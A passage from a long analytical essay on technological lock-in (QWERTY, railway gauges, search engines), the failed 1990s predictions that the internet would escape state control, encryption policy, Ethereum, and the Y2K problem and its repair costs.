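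They thought that only the third degree would show that a market had failed, and said that nobody had found an example.

Puffert replied that the second degree is important enough. The company that owns B can rescue the market only if it knows that B will improve three times as fast as A, and nobody knows the payoffs of a new technology. The economist Kenneth Arrow had already pointed out that Arthur's model was about people with limited information. Puffert also noted that path dependence can decide which company gets rich, even if customers would do equally well with either product.

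In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) accused the sceptics of circular reasoning. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not adopted a better keyboard if one existed. David answered that this test assumes markets correct their mistakes, which was the question in dispute. He also asked why his side should have to prove that the losses were large when the sceptics had not shown that the losses were small.

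David was right that an outcome that is bad for everyone can persist when no single firm would profit from changing it. But McCloskey's example is better than David allowed, because a company with 3,000 typists owns their machines and would get most of the benefit of faster typing without waiting for other firms to switch. If it doesn't switch, that is some evidence that switching doesn't pay today, though not evidence about whether a different choice in 1890 would have been better. Anyone who calls a particular keyboard "the wrong system", as David did in 1985, needs evidence that another one is better.

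### The typing trials

David's evidence concerned the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and a colleague patented in the 1930s. David reported that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that faster typing on the Dvorak keyboard would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis tracked down the Navy report and described it in *Typing Errors*, an article in Reason. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak for about 83 hours, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18 typists practised on QWERTY and gained 28 per cent. But the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent,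 was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and, according to a later researcher, ran the experiment.

That researcher, Earle Strong, ran a more careful trial for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to get back to their old QWERTY speed on Dvorak. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. Two small studies in the 1970s also found that typists needed about 100 hours on Dvorak to get roughly back to their old speed.

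Strong's trial was also small, and it tested whether experienced typists should switch, not which keyboard beginners should learn. Puffert cites studies that put Dvorak's advantage for trained users at 2 to 6 per cent at most, and an estimate of about 10 per cent by the design expert Donald Norman. If Dvorak made a typist 5 per cent faster, she would need about 2,100 hours of typing, roughly a year of full-time work, to make up for 100 hours of training. She might find this worthwhile, but her employer would have less reason to pay for it, because she could take the skill to another firm. Another 100 hours of practice on QWERTY would also make her faster.

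Liebowitz and Margolis therefore won the argument about the ten-day claim, but their case was weaker on how QWERTY came to dominate. They showed that typing contests were common and that fast typists also used other keyboards. But Puffert points out that they never answered David's main explanation, that schools and manuals taught touch typing for QWERTY first. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on rival layouts, but didn't show that many did so in those years.

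Historians still disagree about whether the QWERTY layout was an accident. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, argue that it was a creative and very efficient design for the machines of its day. If they are right, QWERTY is a poor example of chance setting a standard. It is still an example of persistence, because a layout that suited a typewriter of the 1870s remains standard on computers, which have no typebars to jam.

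### Railways, coal wagons and video recorders

Railways provide better evidence of lock-in than keyboards do. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. As Puffert explains, the engineer George Stephenson knew this gauge from a coal tramway near Newcastle and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many engineers would choose a broader gauge if they were starting over, but they don't think the improvement is worth the cost of converting.

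Differences between railway gauges have caused more trouble than the narrowness of the most common gauge. Regions chose different gauges before anyone realised how much traffic would cross between them. North America had six in widespread use by the 1870s and standardised fairly quickly once through traffic grew, partly because the railway companies cooperated. Spain kept its own gauge, and the estimated $5 billion cost of conversion has deterred it from changing. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the mixture of gauges is mostly second-degree path dependence, because the early builders could not have known what later traffic would need.

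The strongest case of waste is the small British coal wagon, which the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked in 1915. According to research by Peter Scott, cited by Puffert, replacing the wagons and the equipment built around them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But many collieries and other firms owned the wagons, and the law required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Britain replaced them only after it nationalised the railways and the mines in the 1940s.

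The wagon case resembles the payroll director's problem with the bank's file format. The wagons were hard to replace because many owners had to act at once under rules that discouraged them, and a single owner could solve that. The case counts as third-degree path dependence if changing the rules earlier would have been worth the trouble, but Scott did not calculate whether it would.

Video recorders are a weaker case. Arthur suggested that JVC's VHS system had beaten Sony's Betamax because rental shops stocked more films for whichever system had more users, and that the better system might have lost. But VHS was well ahead before the rental market developed. Its tapes played longer, which mattered to Americans who wanted to record a whole football game, and JVC had shared its design with other manufacturers. Liebowitz and Margolis gave substantial evidence that Betamax was not the better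 product for most buyers. Increasing returns probably explain why Sony eventually had to withdraw Betamax, but not why VHS took the lead.

Puffert also describes farmers who would like to control pests with helpful insects but can't do so alone, because pesticide drifts in from neighbouring fields. Robin Cowan argued that the light-water reactor became the common design for nuclear power because governments rushed a submarine design into use during the Cold War, and that other designs might have been better with equal development. David's 1985 prediction that economists would find "many more QWERTY worlds" in the past *held in part*. Economists found many outcomes that depended on history, but few in which they could show a large, avoidable loss.

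### Laboratory markets

Historical cases of lock-in are hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened if people had adopted a different keyboard in the 1890s. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, therefore tried to produce lock-in to a worse technology in a laboratory. In each market, four people, two of each of two types, chose between two platforms. Each person gained from having more people of the other type on the same platform, as buyers and sellers do on an auction site. In many of the markets, only the worse platform was available for the first five of 15 rounds.

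The subjects did not get stuck on the worse platform in any of the sixty runs. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes this result and suggests economists should probably abandon the theory of lock-in, except in cases such as languages, where switching is difficult.

But switching is also difficult in the cases David had in mind. The subjects had nothing to relearn and could change platform in the next round, so the experiment left out his condition that investment is hard to undo. They could also see the payoffs, which Puffert thinks people in real cases usually can't. The experiment is good evidence that a head start alone does not protect a worse technology when a few well-informed people can switch freely.

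Even that result depends on the exact payoffs. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform selection in the lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students and got nearly the same outcome. In one version, they then raised the reward for being the only person of your type on the worse platform with both people of the other type from 13 to 24. Nobody receives this reward when all four people are on the same platform, so the change should not have affected which platform was best for the group. The better platform's share stayed above 80 per cent after the first few free rounds with the original payoffs, but was below 30 per cent in the last ten with the higher reward.

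These subjects did not get stuck on the worse platform either. With the higher rewards, 27 per cent of them changed their choice from one round to the next even in the last part of the experiment, compared with 4 per cent under the original payoffs, so Heggedal and Helland say that these failures are not QWERTY outcomes. But they found that people were less likely to choose the better platform if the worse one had started with a monopoly, which means a head start has some effect even in a market where switching is easy.

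### Mainframe buyers

Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, studied the mainframes, or large computers, that US federal agencies acquired between 1972 and 1983. Agencies tended to buy again from the supplier they already had. They may have been locked in, or they may simply have been satisfied, and Greenstein admitted that nobody can fully separate the two explanations.

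In private industry, about 90 per cent of IBM's users stayed with the company, compared with 60 to 80 per cent for its rivals, but federal agencies left IBM unusually often. Some people blamed a congressman thought to favour IBM's competitors. Greenstein found that much of the difference came from agencies with very old IBM machines, such as the 1400 series, which had few compatible successors, so these agencies faced a difficult conversion whichever supplier they chose. Agencies that could upgrade to a compatible IBM machine stayed with IBM about as often as other suppliers' customers stayed with theirs.

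Buyers were therefore locked in partly because their software and data worked on one machine but not on another. Greenstein (1997), in *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors*, identifies operating systems and application programs as the main source of switching costs, meaning the money, time and retraining a user needs to move from one technology to another. He adds that buyers partly choose how dependent they become, through everyday decisions about writing programs and maintaining equipment. The payroll director could have reduced her later switching costs by asking her programmers to avoid features that only one supplier offered.

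It is still unclear how common lock-in was. In *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors*, Greenstein (1995) reviewed the government's studies and concluded that lock-in mattered in several well-documented cases. He also found that other factors weakened it, and that nobody could say whether it mattered widely.

Many users later left mainframes altogether. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) followed large American computing sites as they moved to networks of smaller machines and removed their last mainframe. The data did not support either of the popular explanations for why some sites were slow to move, which were that suppliers had locked them in or that their own computing departments obstructed the change.

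### Paying people to try another search engine

Google handles about 90 per cent of the world's web searches, although anyone can switch to a rival in a minute. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) reports a field experiment on why so few people switch, run with 2,354 American desktop users. A browser extension recorded their searches. At the start, 96 per cent of the participants mostly used Google.

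The researchers asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2 per cent of the Google users switched to Microsoft's Bing, so the effort of changing a setting was not what kept people with Google. The researchers offered most of another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 per cent of the Google users accepted. When the payments ended, these people had to actively choose a search engine, and 33 per cent stayed with Bing. That is about 19 per cent of everyone offered the $10, far more than the 1.2 per cent who switched without having tried it. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

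A third group received $10 to make Bing their default for only two days, after which nobody reminded them to change back. Two months later, 46 per cent of those who had accepted were still using Bing. Of these users, 38 per cent said they preferred it and 42 per cent said they had forgotten or were too lazy to switch back.

Most people still preferred Google, some of them strongly. Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality would more than double Bing's share, from 11 to 24 per cent, but leave Google far ahead. They also tested whether Google stays ahead because more users give it more data, which would be the kind of increasing returns Arthur described. Using Bing's records, they calculated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click on from 23.5 to only 24.8 per cent. They call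 this analysis more speculative.

The experiment covered only desktop computers, and its volunteers were richer and better educated than Americans in general. Still, it found that many Google users had a wrong idea of Bing because they had never used it. Arthur's model leaves out this cause of persistence because it assumes that adopters know what each technology currently offers. Winner's proposal that people give up a technology for a while to see what depends on it would also let them learn from experience.

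### Changing computers and doing without them

In all these studies, people chose between one technology and another. The companies that removed their last mainframe, for example, moved the work to other computers, and governments that change software suppliers also keep using computers. The evidence therefore bears only indirectly on whether a society could give up computing.

Arthur's model cannot show that computers are impossible to give up either, because he assumed that people whose old equipment wears out need a new machine and must choose technology A or B. That assumption may be fair for a modern office, but it is what Weizenbaum was trying to prove.

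Being able to change suppliers easily can deepen dependence on computers. If the payroll director can easily replace a bad supplier, she has less reason to keep clerks who can work on paper. Competition between suppliers also makes computers better and cheaper, which makes paper less attractive by comparison. So even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about keyboards and video recorders, Weizenbaum could still be right about computers.

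David's three conditions also describe how offices came to depend on computers in general. Each bank or tax office that stopped accepting paper made computers more useful to everyone else and paper less so. Paper had once had the same advantages, with trained clerks, printed forms and filing systems that fitted together, but computers displaced it because they were so much better at the work. Increasing returns therefore protect an established technology only against rivals whose advantage is too small to outweigh them. Returning to paper would require people to accept something worse at most office tasks. A government could order everyone to change at once, as Britain in effect did with its coal wagons, but it would still have to train clerks to work with paper records.

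## The hope that networks would escape government control, 1988 to the present

A government can make everyone go back to paper only if it can enforce the order. From 1988, a small group of American programmers and writers argued that governments would soon be unable to enforce their orders on computer networks. They looked forward to this, but assumed that users would still control their own machines.

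### Encryption, rerouting and a world without matter

Timothy May, a physicist who had retired early from the chip maker Intel, put his hope in encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1988) drew on a method from the 1970s that gives each user a public key and a private key. Anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key opens it, so strangers can write to each other secretly without first meeting to agree on a password. If the message also passes through a chain of computers that each have only their neighbours' addresses, an observer can't easily tell who sent it.

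May concluded that people would do business without knowing each other's legal names, and that governments' power to tax and regulate would change completely. He thought computers would become fast enough within ten years to make this "essentially unstoppable". He also expected markets for stolen secrets and assassinations, but wrote that these would not halt the change.

The programmer John Gilmore said, "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." The saying was in print by September 1993, according to O'Toole (2021), which takes it as its title. In an interview, Giganews' *John Gilmore* (2007), Gilmore explained that he had been talking about Usenet, a collection of discussion groups that computers copied to one another. If a computer received its news from three others and one of them censored an article, the article still arrived from the other two.

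Receiving several feeds protects well against accidents because accidents are mostly independent of one another. If each of three feeds loses one article in ten at random, all three lose the same article only once in 1,000. But a government can order every feed in the country to drop the same article, which then gets through only if another feed comes from abroad.

John Perry Barlow, a cattle rancher who wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead, founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, with Gilmore and others in 1990. He was in Davos on 8 February 1996 when President Clinton signed a law that made it a crime to put "indecent" material where children could see it online. That night he wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. At least 40,000 websites were displaying it by the end of the year, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *John Perry Barlow and the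 struggle for the independence of cyberspace*.

Barlow told governments that their laws were based on matter and "there is no matter here". Police can't arrest a message or a pseudonym. He accused seven countries, including China, France and the United States, of building "guard posts at the frontiers of Cyberspace", and predicted that these would work only "for a small time". But he also wrote that internet users would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". That concession defeats most of his argument, because the people in an online conversation have bodies, and the computers that connect them are all in some country.

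### People, equipment and companies

The law professor Jack Goldsmith replied in *The Internet and the Abiding Significance of Territorial Sovereignty* (1998) that the internet is a medium, like the telephone or the smoke signal, through which people in one country communicate with people in another. A state that can't reach a foreign publisher can still punish its own citizens for using the material, make local internet providers block it, and regulate the equipment and software sold in its territory.

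Goldsmith developed the argument with Tim Wu in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). They emphasised intermediaries, such as search engines and credit card companies, which are few, large and easy to find. In 1999 entrepreneurs tried to turn Sealand, an abandoned tower in the North Sea, into a refuge for data that governments wanted to regulate. In *Enforcing Law Online* (2007), a review of the book, Kerr recounts that the venture failed partly because other companies would not work with businesses based there.

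Kerr also retells the story of Jon Postel, the computer scientist who managed the internet's central directory of addresses under a government contract. In 1998 Postel asked the operators of eight of the twelve regional directory computers to treat his own computer as the authority. All eight did, but Postel backed down when a White House official threatened to sue him.

Goldsmith argued that regulation doesn't have to be perfect; it only has to make evasion difficult enough to serve the state's purpose. Kerr points out that how difficult is enough depends on the purpose. A law that keeps 95 per cent of people off gambling sites has mostly succeeded, but one that stops 95 per cent of the copies of a leaked document has probably failed, because anyone can copy the rest.

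In *Foucault in Cyberspace*, Boyle (1997) explained why the enthusiasts had missed this. They thought of law as a ruler's commands backed by threats, so they overlooked how easily a state could get private companies to enforce its rules. This had already happened in December 1995, when German prosecutors threatened the online service CompuServe over pornographic Usenet groups. CompuServe could not block the groups for Germans alone, so it blocked them for its customers everywhere. Customers who could reach Usenet only through CompuServe lost the groups entirely. Goldsmith conceded that such spillovers do real harm, because Americans lost access under a law they had no say in.

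### Yahoo and the borders of the web

In 1997 an American judge struck down a New York internet law and called geography "a virtually meaningless construct on the Internet" (quoted in Goldman, *Geolocation and A Bordered Cyberspace*, 2007). A French court tested that claim three years later, when two French anti-racist groups sued Yahoo. The company's American auction site offered Nazi memorabilia to anyone, and French law forbids its sale. Yahoo replied that it could not exclude French visitors without removing the items for everybody.

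The court asked a panel of experts, who estimated that Yahoo could locate about 70 per cent of users from their IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, according to Quimbee's *League Against Racism and Antisemitism v. Yahoo, Inc*. Asking the other users where they were would raise the figure to about 90 per cent. In November 2000 the court ordered Yahoo to do its best or pay 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo had assets in France that the court could seize, and within weeks the company announced that it would ban such items from its auctions worldwide.

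Yahoo denied that the ruling was the reason, and the French groups never collected the fine. Yahoo also asked American courts to declare the order unenforceable. An appeals court dismissed its suit in 2006 by six votes to five. Some of the six judges thought the court had no power over the French groups, and the others thought the dispute was not ready to decide, according to Opinio Juris' *Ninth Circuit En Banc Dismisses Yahoo! Case* (2006). The court thought it "extremely unlikely" that anyone could impose a penalty on Yahoo's American operations, according to EDRi's *French anti-hate groups win case against Yahoo* (2006).

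So the case supports Goldsmith a little less clearly than people usually suggest, though it does fit the limit he set out in his Financial Times article *Yahoo! Brought To Earth*. He wrote that a country can enforce its rules only against companies with assets there, so most small websites need not worry about foreign law. He also noted that online shops had wanted location software to charge different prices in different places. By 2006 the best services could identify a user's country with 99 per cent accuracy, though a determined user could still fool them.

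### China's filters

Internet traffic leaving China has to pass through a small number of gateways that the state controls. Equipment there blocks banned addresses, while companies inside the country delete forbidden posts and the police arrest some of the people who write them. Boyle, explaining the enthusiasts' view, had compared internet access to a tap with only two settings, "off" and "full", but China restricts some content without cutting off access. It had about 100 million internet users in 2005 and has more than 1.1 billion now, and the filters did not prevent rapid economic growth.

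Some people get past the filters with virtual private networks (VPNs), which send their traffic through a computer abroad, or with code words, such as "cabbage" for democracy. Goldsmith and Wu answered that the government only needs to put a democratic movement "at a major competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Gannon, *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*). Goldsmith also told an interviewer, Ross, that officials can find any anti-censorship site that ordinary users can. That is true of public sites, but less true of a private relay that someone shares only with friends.

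An experiment by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang, published in 2019, suggests that leaks in censorship matter less than one might expect. They gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. When the researchers encouraged students to read these sites for a while, many kept reading afterwards. Like the Google users who had never tried Bing, people may stay with what they know because they underestimate the alternative. A censor can therefore succeed without blocking everyone, but the effect could weaken if enough people tried uncensored news.

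Barlow's prediction that the guard posts would stop working in a world "blanketed in bit-bearing media" *failed*. About three-quarters of the world's people are now online, and the guard posts still work. Gilmore's saying *held* for Usenet but *failed* as a claim about what governments could do to the internet.

### Shutdowns and age checks

A government without good filters can shut off the network instead. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) counts 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India had 65. In 2016, only 28 countries had shutdowns, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* (2026).

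Access Now campaigns against shutdowns, and some of the increase in its count may reflect better monitoring. The count includes blocks on single platforms as well as national blackouts, so the total of 313 is a poor measure of how many people lost access or for how long. The figure for Russia is probably too low. Access Now lists 20 shutdowns by Russian authorities but says there may have been hundreds or thousands.

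Shutdowns partly support Gilmore's claim, because a government that could remove only the posts it disliked would not need to cut off its own banks and shops. People also get information out despite shutdowns. During a five-day blackout in Tanzania in October 2025, people recorded security forces killing civilians and sent the material abroad in small batches. Some people connect by satellite instead, but Access Now recorded 14 shutdowns aimed at satellite connections in 2025, up from four the year before. Blocking can also hurt a government politically. Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025, and the prime minister resigned within a week, after huge protests over the block and corruption.

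Democracies have concentrated on age checks. Since July 2025, Britain has required pornographic sites to verify that visitors are adults, with fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Many people in Britain immediately signed up for VPNs. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025, and within weeks the companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The companies obeyed, but that figure doesn't measure how many children found another way in.

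In 1997 the US Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules that had provoked Barlow's Declaration, partly because most websites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age. About half of American states now have age-check laws for pornography, and in June 2025 the Court upheld the one in Texas. The early internet's freedom therefore depended partly on a government court and partly on technical limits that later disappeared.

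Goldsmith's limit still applies to companies with nothing to seize. In October 2025 the British regulator fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to provide information. 4chan refused to pay and was already suing the regulator in an American court. Britain could still order internet providers to block the site, but that would affect only British visitors.

### Was Barlow making a forecast?

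Cindy Cohn, a lawyer who later led the EFF, thinks critics have misread Barlow. In *Inventing the Future*, Cohn (2019) quotes a 2015 letter in which he said he had known that people were building "the most penetrating and total surveillance system that could be imagined", and had therefore "predicted Utopia, hoping to give Liberty a running start". On this account, Barlow presented an aim as a prediction in the Declaration, hoping that people who believed it would help make it true.

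The letter is weak evidence by itself, since Barlow wrote it nineteen years later, after Snowden's revelations. His actions in the 1990s are better evidence. He had helped found the EFF, a legal defence group, in response to government raids on online services, which suggests he already believed the government could enforce its laws online.

But he made similar claims more calmly in a 1994 article for Wired, preserved in a database of predictions at Elon University. He wrote that digital technology was erasing legal jurisdictions and replacing them with a "perhaps permanently lawless" cyberspace, and suggested that the network's design might make constitutional protection of free speech unnecessary. He probably hoped for this and half believed it. Cohn, who admired him, calls his assertions in the Declaration "factually wrong".

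The defence matters more for judging Barlow than for judging his prediction, which was wrong whatever he meant by it. The prediction was also a risky basis for defending freedom. Boyle warned in 1997 that people who rely on being physically out of reach will be especially vulnerable if they can be reached after all.

### Where governments lost: encryption

May's mechanism held up much better. When a message is encrypted end to end, only the sender's and receiver's devices hold the keys. A state can order the company that carries the message to hand it over, but the company has only scrambled text.

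In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but leave copies of the keys with government agencies. Hardly anyone outside the government bought it. The government also classed strong encryption as a weapon, and for several years companies could generally export only encryption software with keys of 40 bits or fewer.

The EFF showed the effect of such limits in 1998, when a team under Gilmore built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Each additional bit doubles the work, so trying every 56-bit key would take about nine days, and every 128-bit key more than 100 billion billion years. Longer keys add almost no work for the user, which is why May could say in 1992 that "encryption always wins", a remark that Elon University also preserves.

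The export rules broke down over the same decade. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread abroad in 1991, and no one could recall the copies, just as no one can recall copies of downloadable AI models today. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. In 1999 an appeals court sided with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, ruling that the code of an encryption program was speech protected by the Constitution. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, before a larger panel could rehear Bernstein's case.

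Mathematics was only part of the reason. American companies also wanted to sell secure products abroad, and foreign rivals were ready to sell them if the Americans could not. A government that cares less about these sales can still block the software, as Russia did with the messaging app Signal in 2024.

Police have also learned to go around encryption. In 2020 French investigators put spying software on phones that used EncroChat, an encrypted service popular with criminals, and read the messages on the phones themselves. Silk Road, an online drug market, used hidden servers and the digital currency Bitcoin much as May had imagined. In 2013 FBI agents arrested its founder in a San Francisco public library and grabbed his laptop while he was logged in.

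In 2026 the argument is mostly about whether companies must build in a way for the police to get access. Critics reply that someone else will find it. They can point to 2024, when Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps, after which US officials recommended encrypted messaging. The disputes of the last two years have gone different ways:

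- In Britain, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for online backups in February 2025 after the government secretly ordered it to provide access.
- In the European Union, national governments agreed in November 2025 on a version of a child protection law that would not force messaging services to scan private messages.
- In Canada, Signal may leave the country over the encryption and data retention rules in Bill C-22, according to a November 2026 episode of the law professor Michael Geist's podcast. The government had offered a "minor opening" on encryption, which Geist thought left the central question unanswered.

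May's prediction that governments would be unable to stop the spread of strong encryption has *held* so far, at least in democracies, and billions of people now use encryption without noticing. His forecast about taxes is formally *undecided* because he gave no date for it, but it has done badly. The technology that was supposed to cause the change is widespread, and rich countries still collect about a third of their national income in tax. Much of that comes through employers and shops, and employers report wages to the tax office whatever apps their employees use to talk to each other.

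### Programs that nobody could stop

In 2015 programmers launched Ethereum, a network of thousands of computers that keep identical copies of one ledger and run the same programs. On its website, they promised applications that would run "without any possibility of downtime, censorship, fraud or third party interference". No single operator can switch off such a program, because the other computers keep running it.

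The first big test was The DAO, an investment fund that had no managers and consisted of a program. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. The program mistakenly sent investors their withdrawals before reducing their balances. An investor with 100 ether could use her own program to withdraw it and request a second withdrawal as soon as the 100 arrived. The fund would still show a balance of 100, so it would pay her another 100. On 17 June someone used this method to take 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million.

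The fund's rules kept the attacker from spending the money for several weeks. In that time, Ethereum's developers wrote new software that moved the money to an account from which investors could claim refunds, and most of the network adopted the software on 20 July. A minority objected that the fund's program had run exactly as written, and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

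The promise failed in this case. No individual user could have reversed the theft, but enough users acting together could, just as banks acting together could change their payment file format. The users did so only in an unusual emergency. When a bug froze more than 500,000 ether belonging to other users in 2017, the community decided not to recover the funds.

Tornado Cash, an Ethereum program that mixes people's money to hide where it came from, was harder for the authorities to stop because its developers had given up the power to change it. The US Treasury banned Americans from using it in 2022, after North Korean hackers had laundered money through it. Many users left, but the program kept running. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the ban the next year. Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court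 sentenced one of them to more than five years in prison for money laundering in 2024, and an American jury convicted another in 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transfer business.

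## What happened when computer systems failed or were taken out, 1998 to the present

The US Treasury wanted to stop Tornado Cash but could not. Most organisations worry instead that a program they rely on will stop. A large outage is an unplanned version of the experiment Winner proposed, because people find out what depended on the machine.

Outages are an imperfect test of whether people could give computers up. They come without notice, so they make life without computers look harder than it would be with time to prepare. They also end quickly, so people can postpone their work. If a payroll computer breaks for a day in the middle of the month, most employees will never know, and their employer learns little about running payroll on paper for a year. Governments that deliberately took a system out provide better evidence about lasting removal.

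### Two missing digits

Programmers in the 1960s usually stored a year as two digits, so that 68 meant 1968. Computer memory then cost about $1 a byte, so leaving out the "19" saved about $2 for every date in memory. Arithmetic with two-digit years works as long as both dates fall in the same century. For a loan that runs from 1998 to 2005, a program would subtract 98 from 5 and get minus 93 years, or 93 years if it ignored the sign. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, includes a similar example.

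By then memory was about a million times cheaper, but programs still stored years as two digits. New programs had to exchange data with old ones, and keeping the old format was simplest. Programmers had also expected their work to be obsolete long before 2000. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs before he became chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress it "never entered our minds" that they would last more than a few years (quoted in Thomas 2017, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*). This is a clear case of embedding, since a choice that programmers thought was temporary became the standard for the next forty years.

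People feared the fault because it could occur everywhere at once. A spare computer normally protects an organisation because two machines seldom break on the same day, but a spare that runs the same program misreads the date at the same moment as the original.

Tests showed that the danger was real. When Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants forward to 31 December 1999, the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear plant set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. The food company Kraft examined 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates. Only about three of those had a fault, but Kraft would have had to stop a production line if it could not be sure that the food was safely cooked.

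The largest uncertainty concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pipelines and medical devices. A British government report estimated that the world had about 7 billion embedded systems. In early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail, which would mean 140 to 210 million failures. Nobody could find and test every chip. Some people foresaw the end of the world as they knew it, and a fair number stored canned food and bottled water.

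### The repairs and the remaining failures

Programmers could repair a system properly by changing every year to four digits, in every file and in every other system that shared the data. Many chose a cheaper method called windowing. They kept two-digit years and set the program to read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This postponed the problem, and some programs with that window failed in January 2020.

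The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates ran from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that they rest on thin evidence.

Very little went wrong when the date changed to 2000. Some credit card machines rejected valid cards, and bus ticket machines jammed in Australia. Fifteen nuclear reactors reportedly shut down, but no well-known safety incident resulted. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250, as if a film had been rented for a hundred years. Repairs caused some of the problems. A mistaken fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and an Australian utility that had hurriedly replaced its systems could no longer bill its customers properly and ran out of money.

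The most serious known harm from the millennium bug in Britain was discovered only months later. Software at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so underestimated their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, 150 women received wrong results over four months. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions.

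### Did the repairs avert a disaster?

The Senate committee concluded in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that the spending had been necessary, but the economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money had been wasted. Both were defending their earlier positions, since the committee had campaigned for repairs and Quiggin had said in 1999 that the problem was overstated. Thomas, who sides with the committee, had led the consultancy Deloitte's Y2K work.

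Quiggin's best evidence comes from countries that did little to prepare for the year 2000 problem. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and Eastern Europe had more urgent concerns. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Yet Europe had no serious trouble at midnight on 1 January 2000, and unprepared schools and small firms in English-speaking countries also reopened normally.

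Italy did more than a little to prepare for Y2K, though it spent much less than the United States. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded to coordinate national efforts, compared countries' spending per telephone line, using lines as a rough measure of how many computers each country had. In 1999 Italy spent about $97 per line and the United States $195. The gap over the whole decade was wider, because Americans had started earlier. The American total of $100 billion comes to about $580 per line, so if Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, it spent about a sixth as much per line. Some countries got by on far less than Italy. Bulgaria spent $2 per line, compared with $318 in Sweden.

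Late starters also paid less for repairs. Repairing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but only a few cents by the end, because programmers had built tools that automated most of the work. An accounting program of 500,000 lines would have cost at least $500,000 to repair in 1996, but about $15,000 at three cents a line. Italian firms also bought equipment and software that international suppliers had already corrected. Italy therefore had many of the same repairs at a lower price, which makes it a poor example of a country without them. Quiggin replied that Australia should then have waited too. That might have been wise for Australia alone, but somebody had to pay for the first tools, and the countries with the most computers had the most to lose by waiting.

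The alarm about embedded chips was wrong. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001 per cent, or 70,000 failures among 7 billion systems instead of 140 million or more. Most of the chips had never depended on the date, and no repair programme accounted for so large a drop.

For other systems, Quiggin recommended "fix on failure", which means repairing something only after it breaks. He pointed out that over 70 per cent of companies had already had date failures before 2000, and the public had noticed almost none of them. His argument is strong for failures that are easy to see. If the payroll computer crashes in January, the director can pay everyone December's wages again while a programmer fixes it. But if it calculates long-service bonuses from the wrong year, she may underpay people for months before anybody complains.

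Quiggin made an exception for a few critical systems that have to run without interruption. The Sheffield software would not have qualified, because a laboratory can wait a day for a repair. It did harm because it kept running and nobody knew it was wrong. A better exception would have covered the much larger number of systems whose errors are serious and hard to notice.

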